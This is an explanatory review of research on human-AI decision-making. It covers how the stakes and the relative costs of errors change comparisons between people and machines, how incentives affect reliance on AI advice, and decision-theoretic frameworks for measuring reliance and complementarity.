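The machine is 7 points more accurate than the doctor. But the doctor has two fewer misses and nine more false alarms, so the doctor's errors do less harm overall if a miss is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The machine's performance margin is positive if we measure accuracy, but negative if we count a miss as 10 times as harmful as a false alarm. Margin and stakes are therefore not independent dimensions, and a framework can't measure one without assuming something about the other.

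Whether there is synergy also depends on the stakes. The doctor with the machine is less accurate than the machine alone, so there is no synergy if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the same decisions show synergy.

The break-even point also depends on how common the disease is. If 50 of the 100 patients were sick, the same doctor would be right 87.5% of the time and the same machine 82.5%, so the doctor would be better even if both kinds of error were equally bad. Experimenters who make half the cases positive, as Lai and Tan did with fake reviews, can therefore change the margin between human and machine without changing the skill of either.

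Sometimes the reversal happens only because the machine has the wrong cutoff. A machine that calculates probabilities can flag more patients when misses are more harmful, and it might then catch as many cases as the doctor with fewer false alarms. A fair comparison would set the machine's cutoff for the stakes of the task before measuring the margin.

In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment on false plans, whether people or the machine made better decisions depends on the stakes. People who could overrule the machine caught fewer lies than it did (25% against 76%) but accepted more true statements (76% against 60%). If half the statements are lies, the people's decisions do less harm overall when a false accusation is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a missed lie. Their reluctance to accuse might therefore be reasonable where a false accusation does serious harm.

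### Who bears each mistake?

In the hotel review experiment, participants earned two cents for a right answer, so they lost the same amount for either mistake and their threshold was 50%. On a real website, a false alarm harms an honest reviewer and perhaps the hotel they praised. A miss harms travelers who book a bad hotel and competing hotels that don't buy fake reviews. The website makes the decision, but neither mistake does it much direct harm.

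In cancer screening, a false alarm means further tests and worry for a healthy woman, and a miss means later treatment for a woman with cancer. Before the screening, each woman faces both risks, so she could weigh them for herself. She might still disagree with her doctor about the ratio of one harm to the other. Even a correct detection can do harm if the cancer would never have caused trouble. When a doctor has to choose among many diseases, one ratio isn't enough, because each wrong diagnosis does a different amount of harm.

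The ratio is hardest to settle for bail, because the two mistakes mostly harm different people. Unnecessary jail harms a defendant who would have behaved well, while a release that goes wrong harms a future victim, and neither person can make the trade-off for the other.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Lai and colleagues describe experiments that distinguish missing court, committing a nonviolent crime and committing a violent crime, and few people would consider all three equally serious. The threshold formula also assigns no harm to jailing someone who would otherwise have committed a crime, but a person who objects to jailing people before conviction could reject that assumption.

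In Dane County, judges clearly did better than the risk score's recommendations on new crimes in general only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. By the formula, someone who accepts that ratio should impose cash bail only when the chance of a new arrest is above 64%. New crimes occurred in only about 28% of cases, so few defendants would pass that threshold unless judges could predict crime very well. Yet judges imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases. Anyone who uses this ratio to argue that the judges did better should therefore probably also think the judges were too strict.

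### What happens when researchers raise the stakes?

Most experiments on stakes change how much participants can win or lose, not the relative cost of the two mistakes. Multiplying both costs by 50 leaves the threshold unchanged. If people behave differently, it must be because they try harder, feel more pressure or had not been trying to maximize their payment before.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a bonus for correct predictions did not significantly change how often people adopted a machine's answers or how much they said they trusted it. In the experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed dating events would want to see their dates again. Each worker made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the machine's answer. Some earned a flat $1.50, while others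 also earned 10 cents for each correct final prediction. The researchers warned that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

A larger difference in payment did change behavior in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), in which 114 people solved difficult mazes with an AI's suggestions. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People followed wrong suggestions less often when they could earn 50 cents, with an estimated difference of 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting the AI's path through the maze had an even larger effect, 2.47 on the same scale, probably because it made the AI's mistakes much easier to see. According to the researchers, people weigh the effort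 of checking the AI against what they gain from being right, so a higher reward or an easier check makes them less likely to follow it blindly.

Higher stakes had the opposite effect in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025). Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of invented creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and they could earn a £4.50 bonus, but would start to lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%.

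The higher-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) but was not more accurate. It also followed more of the AI's wrong answers, a small to medium effect (*r* = 0.27). Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this let them share the responsibility.

That explanation is uncertain, partly because the experiment was small. Both groups also gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so it isn't clear that people felt the difference in stakes. If they took the story seriously, they may have had good reason to change their threshold, because the story described a miss as more dangerous and the treatment as more invasive. Accuracy counts a miss and an unnecessary treatment equally, so it can't show whether they adjusted the threshold well.

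### When people can decline to answer

Outside the laboratory, people can often postpone a decision or ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, similarly let participants decline to answer. They chose six questions about small visual details in films because their AI nearly always got them wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Others had no money at stake.

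The first figure in each table cell is for people with nothing at stake, and the second is for people with money at stake.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Stakes repeated before each question (843 people) | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| AI's answer shown automatically (853 people) | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

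Having money at stake made people with the AI more accurate in all three experiments. In the two where they could choose whether to consult it, they also consulted it less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. But even with money at stake, people with the AI declined far less often than people without it.

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first of the three experiments, people who had the AI and money at stake gave an average confidence rating of about 74. If we read that as a percentage, answering made sense for most of them given what they believed, but their belief was badly wrong. Higher stakes can encourage people to check a belief, but don't help much if people have no way to do so.

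Marcoccia and colleagues designed the advice to be bad, so relying on it less was bound to improve accuracy. On the hotel reviews, where the machine was much better than people, relying on it less would make people less accurate. The effect of stakes on accuracy therefore depends partly on the performance margin.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also studied how people use AI answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted reasoning test. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

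### Do people avoid machines when a decision is serious?

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students chose between an algorithm and a human expert, whereas the experiments described so far gave people a machine's advice or let them ask for it. Each student read one of six scenarios and learned that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Students earned €4 if their choice succeeded, so the algorithm was the better choice in every scenario.

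In the three serious scenarios (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), 51% chose the algorithm. In the three less serious ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts), 71% did (p = 0.014). But these scenarios differ in many ways besides their seriousness. Students may have known, for example, that computers already forecast the weather well, and may have doubted that computers could assess a criminal case.

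A follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), removed this problem by using a single business decision. Half of the 150 students read that the decision would hardly affect the company, and the other half read that a mistake could threaten the company's survival. The success rates were again 70% and 60%, and everyone could earn €1.

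Among students, 17% chose the expert when little was at stake and 31% did when the company's survival was at stake. This difference is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056). The researchers emphasize the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 12% to 36% (p = 0.008). Subtracting them from the totals shows that the share fell from 30% to 21% among the other 51 students. Those groups are very small, but the contrast is a reason to wait for a larger experiment before concluding that serious consequences make people avoid algorithms.

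The stakes in both experiments were also imaginary. A student who chose the expert lowered their chance of a small payment by 10 percentage points, but the choice harmed no patient or company.

### Can researchers study trust without real risk?

Some researchers think that experiments with nothing at risk can't measure trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as a person's belief that the machine will act in their interest, and a willingness to be vulnerable to what it does. The person must think that an outcome they don't want is possible. For example, a loan officer who uses a computed credit score knows that the score could be wrong and that the borrower might then default.

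By this definition, asking people whether they trust a machine on a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because people who already know the answer, or don't care whether it is right, aren't depending on the machine. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want researchers to check, before claiming to study trust, that participants see a real possibility of a bad outcome.

Vereschak and colleagues make a similar argument in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2021). They prefer to call the attitude confidence when there is no vulnerability. Only about a quarter of the papers they reviewed defined trust, and only 3 of the 11 definitions mentioned vulnerability. They recommend putting something at stake for participants, but leave open how far imaginary outcomes can replace real ones.

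Researchers who pay small bonuses can reply that losing even 10 cents is undesirable and possible, which is all the definition requires. They can also say that many experiments measure reliance and accuracy, which researchers can observe whether or not anyone trusts the machine. This seems right, and it limits the objection to claims about trust, but it doesn't show that people would rely on the machine in the same way if more were at stake.

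There is little evidence on that question. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 paid bonuses, and researchers often described such payments as a way to simulate stakes or motivate people. Only 12 of the papers discussed what effect the payments might have had, and the few that varied them on purpose got mixed results. Researchers rarely explained how they set the size of a bonus. Kaur and colleagues ask whether bonuses and penalties really create higher stakes, and suggest comparing behavior in experiments with behavior in real settings.

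### Judges and doctors who answer for the outcome

These experiments can show that a mechanism exists, for example that some people check a machine more carefully when a mistake costs them money, but not how strong it would be for a judge or a doctor. The most anyone could lose in the film experiments was 60 cents, and professionals may already be trying as hard as they can. In the chest X-ray experiment, paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

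Unlike a bonus, professional blame also falls unevenly on the two mistakes. A judge may face public anger when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can point to a jailed defendant who would have behaved well. Suppose society counts an unnecessary jailing as 2 and a release that goes wrong as 1, so the threshold for jailing is 67%. If the judge adds 3 to a bad release for blame, it counts as 4, and their personal threshold falls to 2/(2 + 4) = 33%. They would then jail many people whom society would prefer to release, even if they estimated every risk correctly.

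A machine's recommendation can also change the blame, as may have happened in Kentucky. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a bad release from 3 to 1, the judge's threshold rises to 50%, although the defendant's risk is the same. Blame for a bad release is probably greatest just before an election, which is consistent with judges relying more on recommendations to detain at that time. The students who preferred a human expert for serious decisions had no such reason to follow the machine, because nobody would blame them for either choice.

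Doctors may face a similar imbalance if a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a complaint than an unnecessary test. But a doctor's false alarms are easier to see than a judge's, because the follow-up test comes back negative.

An experiment could imitate a judge's position more closely by fining participants only for releases that go wrong and never telling them how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Researchers could then vary the fine, with and without a machine's recommendation, and compare each participant's threshold with the one the formula predicts.

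## Can decision theory put different tasks on one scale?

Decision theory can express people's results with a machine as a share of the best result they could have achieved. That makes very different tasks comparable, provided researchers can describe each task fully and agree on how bad each mistake is. But the share people achieve on one task poorly predicts the share they will achieve on another.

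### What is a decision problem?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, describe a task as a decision problem with these parts:

- The state is the fact the person doesn't know when deciding, such as whether a flight will be late.
- The prior is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case.
- The signals are the information about the case, including any machine prediction. Researchers also have to know how often each signal occurs with each state.
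- The actions are the responses the person can choose from.
- The payoffs give a score to every combination of action and state.

In one example, people decide whether to book a flight. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. If the chance of a delay is *q*, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5*q* dollars on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3*q* dollars, so booking is better when *q* is below about 36%.

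Someone who books when the chance of a delay is 20% has therefore decided well, even if the flight is late. Scoring that decision only by its outcome would mistake bad luck for bad judgment. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to compare each person's decision with the best choice given what that person knew.

### Did participants know enough to decide well?

For the same reason, Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the experiment provided enough information for a perfectly rational person to identify the best decision.

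Suppose participants in the flight experiment learn that a machine correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay for the flight they are considering. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and they shouldn't book. If only 10 in 100 are late, the machine flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 punctual flights. The chance of a delay is 8 in 26, or 31%, and they should book. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which choice is better.

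Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition (7 in every condition and 3 in some), while 25 did not and 4 reported too little detail to tell. Only 7 used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge them.

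The experiments that failed this test can still show that a machine made people more accurate, but not that people relied on it too much or too little. Their results are also hard to compare across tasks, because participants may have guessed different priors or payoffs.

The condition may seem too strict for people who already know the subject, such as doctors. Hullman and colleagues reply that a study that relies on this knowledge also tests whether people's beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They suggest treating the person's own answer as one of the signals.

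When an experiment does meet the condition, a person can lose points in four ways:

- They start with the wrong prior, for example by expecting few fake reviews when half are fake.
- They misread a signal, for example by overlooking the machine's label.
- They update their beliefs badly, as the radiologists did when they counted the same evidence twice.
- They choose the wrong action for their beliefs, for example by calling a review genuine when they think it is probably fake.

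Misunderstanding the instructions can cause any of these. Hullman and colleagues leave open when researchers can measure each loss separately.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the shortfall into two parts that researchers can estimate. They assume that the person has their own answer, sees the machine's, and chooses between them. They then compare the person's score with three standards:

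- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Beating it is synergy.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational decider who sees each case and both answers, and follows whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.
- The same-rate benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the machine as often as the real person does when the two disagree.

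Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Given the available information, the machine has a 90% chance of being right in each of 60 clear cases and a 40% chance in each of the 40 doubtful ones. The person follows the machine in 50 of the clear cases and 30 of the doubtful ones.

| | Times the machine is followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 70 |
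| Benchmark | 60 | 78 |
| Same-rate benchmark | 80 | 74 |
| Real person | 80 | 64 |

The person gets 14 fewer answers right than the benchmark. They lose four of these by following the machine too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 10 by following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. To compare the losses across experiments, the researchers divide each one by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 8 answers here.

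The two losses may need different remedies. Stating the machine's overall accuracy might help someone who follows it too often, while someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs to know where it fails. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a remedy for one will probably affect the other.

### Rescoring the hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues applied this method to Lai and Tan's data and found the benchmark only slightly above the baseline. The machine was so much better than people that even a rational decider would rarely gain by choosing a person's answer over the machine's. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying synergy.

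Guo and colleagues also found that people who saw the machine's stated accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but less discrimination loss. This is surprising, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review. They suggest that people can learn from it how the machine's answers relate to the truth, which they can't learn from highlights. People who saw the machine's label hadn't first judged the review without it, so the split between the two losses is less certain than in an experiment that records both answers.

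A simpler calculation measures improvement over chance. Half the reviews were fake, so someone with no information about a review would be right 50% of the time, and someone who always copied the machine would be right 87% of the time. The attainable gain is 37 points. People who saw only the machine's label scored 61.9%, which is 11.9 points above chance, or about 32% of that gain. People who also saw the machine's accuracy scored 74.6%, or about 66% of the gain.

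The same calculation makes the comparison with Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment on false plans more precise. Their machine was right 69% of the time, and people who could overrule it were right 51% of the time. About half the statements were lies, so guessing would score about 50%, and people gained roughly 1 of the 19 points available above that, or 5%. Because this share is also much smaller, the smaller number of available points can't fully explain why people gained so little on plans.

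The 37 points probably understate what people could have gained, because people also read the reviews. To justify overruling a label that is right 87% of the time, a reader needs evidence that is at least 87/13, or about 6.7, times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. A reader who knows the hotel might have such evidence, for example when a review praises a swimming pool that doesn't exist. If readers had decisive knowledge about 10 reviews in 100, the machine would already be right on about 8.7 of them, so readers could correct about 1.3 and the ceiling would rise from 87% to 88.3%.

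The text also contains more information than the label. In the later experiment by Lai and colleagues, BERT was right on 90.9% of the test reviews. The true ceiling is unknown, but if we take BERT's accuracy as the ceiling, the two groups captured about 29% and 60% of the attainable gain instead of 32% and 66%.

The starting point also matters. If the benchmark were 88%, the gain over the 87% baseline would be only 1 point, and people at 74.6% would fall short of the benchmark by more than 13 times that gain. Yet the same people captured two-thirds of the gain over chance. Dividing by the gap between benchmark and baseline can therefore make people look terrible on tasks where combining their judgment with the machine's could add almost nothing.

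### Two more experiments

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from the American law school admission test, in which the machine was about as accurate as people. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people follow the machine too much. People did follow it more often than the benchmark would, but this caused little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People achieved only a small part of the possible synergy.

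Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested, giving both a yes-or-no answer and a probability. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who saw the machine's prediction immediately and people who first answered alone. In the reanalysis, answering alone first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues also concluded that people were better at giving probabilities than at giving yes-or-no answers. They scored both by subtracting the squared error from 1, which gives probabilities higher scores even when a person's knowledge is the same. Someone who correctly believes that the chance of rearrest is 70% averages 0.70 by answering "yes" and 0.79 by answering "70%". Comparing each type of answer with its own baseline is fairer, and Guo and colleagues did this too. People with the machine's help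 did better than people alone when they gave probabilities, but about the same when they answered yes or no.

### Bail, diagnosis and deception as decision problems

The table below describes each example task as a decision problem. The reviews column follows the description by Guo and colleagues, and the bail column follows the Dane County trial. The diagnosis column follows an analysis that used blood tests as the ground truth for X-rays from a Boston hospital. Italics mark entries that nobody can yet fill in.

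| | Fake hotel reviews | Bail | Diagnosis from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the writer had stayed at the hotel | Whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released | Whether the patient's heart is working badly, according to two blood tests |
| Prior | 50% fake in the experiment; *share on real websites* | *Share of all defendants, including those held in jail* | Share of patients in the hospital's records |
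| Signals | Review, machine's label, reader's own judgment | Risk scores, police account, hearing; *how well the hearing predicts behavior* | X-ray, machine's prediction, radiologist's report; *what the radiologist saw but didn't report* |
| Actions | Genuine or fake | Signature release or cash bail | A probability from 0 to 100% |
| Payoffs | One point for a right answer; *agreed harm of each mistake on a real website* | *Agreed harm of unnecessary bail and of a release that goes wrong* | 1 minus the squared error; *agreed harm of a missed case and of a false alarm* |
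| Best attainable score | At least 87%; *exact ceiling* | *Any reliable figure* | An estimate from the reports and five machines; *ceiling for a radiologist using everything they know* |

Bail has the most gaps, partly because of the selective labels problem. Guo and colleagues describe a version with no gaps, in which participants predict rearrest from a written profile and earn 50 cents for each right answer. However, this version describes the online worker's task rather than the judge's.

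### What is a machine's information worth?

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of information by how much it would improve a rational person's average payoff. In its example, someone decides whether to take an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one lowers the payoff by 100, and carrying one on a dry day lowers it by 50.

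Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, with an average loss of 30. Now suppose the forecast is "wet" on half the days, when the chance of rain is 50%, and "dry" on the other half, when it is 10%. The average loss is 25 from taking the umbrella on "wet" days and 10 from leaving it at home on "dry" days. The overall average is 17.5, so the forecast is worth 12.5.

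The forecast is worth nothing to someone who already gets the same information from the clouds. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure how much a machine's prediction adds to what a rational observer could learn from the person's own decisions. This makes the performance margin less important, because a machine can add little even if it is far more accurate than the person, or a lot even if it is less accurate.

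Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to newer models in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. A higher score on a fixed test shows that the machine's information has become more valuable on its own. But the machine's usefulness to a person depends on how valuable its information is when combined with what the person already knows.

In the Boston X-rays, each of the five machines added at least 20% of the total available value beyond what the radiologists' reports contained. The reports also added information beyond each machine's output. These results may understate what the radiologists knew, because software had reduced each report to labels such as "positive", "negative" and "uncertain".

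Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. The machine's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, people's own decisions about 15%, and people's decisions with the machine's help about 30%. This 30% can't be compared directly with the 32% of the attainable gain that people captured when they saw the label on hotel reviews. The 30% is what a rational observer could learn from people's decisions, while the 32% is based on the scores people actually got. For example, someone who got every two-answer question wrong would score zero, but their answers would have full information value because an observer could reverse them.

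### Does more valuable information help people more?

Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two machines. The machines were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them. It could therefore add more to people's own estimates. Some people also saw how much each feature affected the machine's prediction, and some of those saw highlights on features where the machine had information that people tended to lack.

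The table shows how many percentage points each machine took off people's average error.

| | Machine with more to add | Machine with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Effect of each feature | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Effect of each feature, with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

The machine with more information to add helped more only when people saw the highlights. Across all participants, the difference between the machines was not significant (p = 0.555). People may need to see where a machine has information they lack before that information can help them.

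Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed data from 1,088 people on four tasks with two possible answers each. They report that the value the machine could add predicted how much people improved. Both are measured here as reductions in squared error. The last column divides people's improvement by the value the machine could add, but this is only a rough comparison because the two figures are measured from different baselines.

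| Task | Value the machine could add | Actual improvement | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

The order is right except for the last two tasks, but the shares vary threefold. If a researcher used the average share from the other three tasks, 31%, to predict the improvement on the census task, the prediction would be about 0.036, more than two and a half times the real improvement. Four tasks are also far too few to establish a pattern.

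### Predicting new ways of working together

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) predict behavior, but only on a task they have already measured. They first estimate how often people are right for each probability a machine might give them. They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it is all they need to know about people to find the best way to divide the work.

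The main assumption is that how well people do depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see "70%" must do equally well whether the machine's original estimate was 70% or the researchers averaged a set of 50% and 90% estimates. This assumption can fail if people and the machine find the same cases easy.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with probabilities from GPT-4o. People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different cases. When GPT-4o gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better by copying it. The researchers used the resulting curve to predict accuracy under five arrangements, then tested those predictions with new participants.

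| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people see its estimates on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people judge the rest without individual estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see its estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
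| People decide everything without individual estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The third arrangement repeated the first stage, so the prediction for it was not about a new design. The largest error, 1.6 points, was on the last arrangement, probably because cases that were easy for the machine were also slightly easier for people.

The same curve can predict the effect of a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. With Sol, the best arrangement would give people 13.9% of the cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o on the same sample. It would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than letting Sol decide everything. If people decided every case using Sol's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Nobody has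 tested this assumption.

The curve may not apply to another task, because people can weigh the same evidence very differently. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a similar updating model to the fact-checkers and to the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment. In these models, a weight of 1 is correct for independent evidence. The fact-checkers gave the machine's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, while the radiologists gave 0.26 and about 0.9, respectively.

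Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. The machine gives a 90% probability that it is true, while the person's own independent evidence points to 30%. Combining them correctly gives 79%. With the fact-checkers' weights the result is about 60%, and with the radiologists' it is about 46%, so the fact-checkers would answer "true" and the radiologists "false". The decision problem is the same for both, so we can't predict someone's answer from its description alone. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

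### Who decides the payoffs?

A comparison across tasks also needs agreed payoffs, because the ratio between the harms of a miss and a false alarm determines when it is worth acting. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio can be unclear, for example because doctors weigh a missed case differently in younger and older patients. They therefore compare the value of information at every possible threshold for acting. If one machine's information is at least as valuable as another's at every threshold, it is the better source whatever the payoffs are.

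Often, though, neither source is better at every threshold. In the earlier example, whether the doctor or the machine did better depended on how bad a miss was, so people would still have to agree on the payoffs to choose between them. The method also ranks information by its best possible use, so it can't rank how well people use it.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* proposes a scheme that needs no explicit payoffs and records only whether the person, the machine and the final decision were right on each case. The researchers applied it to seven clinical studies and reported a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine makes people less likely to correct its errors. But counting right answers still involves a choice of payoffs, because it treats every mistake as equally bad.

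A commenter on Jessica Hullman's 2023 blog post pointed out that people often can't state their values clearly and may need help working them out. Hullman agreed, and noted that computer scientists usually treat payoffs as given. Hullman and colleagues later suggested that researchers could first study what people in a field care about, then run a second experiment that gives new participants payoffs based on those values.

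They also answer critics who say that fixed payoffs remove the variety of real people's values. They argue that when researchers leave the payoffs vague, the variety in responses may come from participants guessing what the researchers want. Participants don't automatically bring the goals they would have in a courtroom or a hospital.

Hullman and colleagues also say they don't assume that people are rational. They use the rational decider as a standard for measuring people's performance, much as a test has a perfect score even if nobody achieves it. This is a good answer to the complaint that people don't calculate probabilities, but it means the standard can't be used to predict what they will do.

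A fully specified experiment can still leave out important parts of the real task. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which people decide whether to vote in a simulated election, but their votes don't affect the result. If voting costs 25 cents and participants understand the rules, their best decision is never to vote, so the study reveals little about real voters. The researchers accept that applying any experiment's results to the real world "will always be a leap of faith."

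## Can a map of tasks predict results on new ones?

Researchers have used a map of tasks to predict how well groups of people would do on new tasks. The predictions had clearly smaller errors than simpler guesses did, but the errors were still large. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for people working with machines. It would be harder, because the gap between human and machine performance changes with every new model.

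### A map built for teams

Experiments have produced conflicting results for decades on when a group does better than a person working alone. Xinlan Emily Hu, who studies teams, told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that most of these experiments used only one or a few tasks. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting, Gandhi, Watts and Almaatouq, 2026) compares many tasks on the same dimensions.

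The researchers collected 102 tasks from published experiments and wrote 24 questions about them, mostly taken from older classifications. One question was whether a task has an objectively correct solution, and another was what fraction of the effort is creative thinking. The researchers answered one question themselves, and trained online workers answered the rest. About 23 workers rated each task, and the researchers averaged their ratings to get scores from 0 to 1.

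Each task therefore has 24 scores, which place it at a point in a 24-dimensional space. The distance between two points measures how different the tasks are. Suppose we use only two dimensions, and three of the tasks have these invented scores:

| Task | Answer can be shown to be correct | Creative effort |
|---|---|---|
| Making words from letters | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Writing an advertisement | 0.1 | 0.7 |
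| Unscrambling words | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The distance between two tasks is the square root of the summed squared differences. Making words is 0.81 from writing an advertisement (√(0.8² + 0.1²)) but 0.40 from unscrambling words. A typology by the psychologist Joseph McGrath instead puts making words and writing advertisements in the same category, because both involve generating ideas. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, groups outperformed the best individuals at making words but not at writing advertisements.

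Plain distance can mislead, though. Seven of the 24 dimensions concern whether people can show that an answer is correct, so this idea counts seven times. Hu and colleagues chose not to merge similar dimensions in advance, preferring to use predictions to find out which ones matter.

### Predicting five new tasks

Hu and colleagues built 20 of the tasks at three levels of complexity and had 1,231 people do them alone or in groups of three or six. They matched each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. A group has a strong advantage if it outperforms the best of those people, and a weak advantage if it outperforms one picked at random. These measures resemble synergy and augmentation.

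The results also resemble those for people working with machines. Groups outperformed a random individual in 93% of the group conditions, but the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups did from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Tasks within one of McGrath's categories varied almost as much as tasks in general. Even complexity had no consistent effect. It increased small groups' weak advantage in assigning students to rooms but reduced groups' advantage in the game Whac-a-Mole.

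The researchers then fitted statistical models to 15 of the tasks and predicted the results on the other five. Every model except the simple average also used the group's size and the task's complexity. The table shows the root mean squared error, a kind of average error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The errors are in units of group advantage, which is the group's score divided by the individual's, so an advantage of 1 means a tie.

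| Information about the task | Error for strong advantage | Error for weak advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 dimensions | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Only the dimensions based on McGrath's typology | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| McGrath's categories | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| None (average of the 15 fitted tasks) | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |

McGrath's categories predicted no better than ignoring the task. The full map did much better, reducing the error from 0.37 to 0.28. MIT Sloan's press release about the work, *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), says the task explains 40% to 43% of the variance. This probably describes the same improvement, because the squared error fell by about 43%.

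An error of 0.28 is still large. If the map predicts a tie between a group and the best individual, the group could easily do 28% better or worse, so a manager often couldn't tell which to choose.

Five held-out tasks are also very few. Hu and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling results from those five, so their estimate doesn't account for how the errors would change with different tasks.

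The best predictor of group advantage was whether people can show that an answer is correct, followed by creative effort. But Hu and colleagues did not vary these features independently. With 24 dimensions and only 15 tasks, researchers can't isolate each dimension's effect, even if the dimensions together predict well.

### Why sample many experiments?

The Task Space is an example of integrative experiment design, Almaatouq and colleagues' term for sampling experiments from a map of possible ones. The map can include any choice researchers make, not just the task. For an experiment on fake reviews, the map's dimensions could include the size of the bonus, the number of reviews and the wording of the instructions. Theories rarely specify whether such choices matter.

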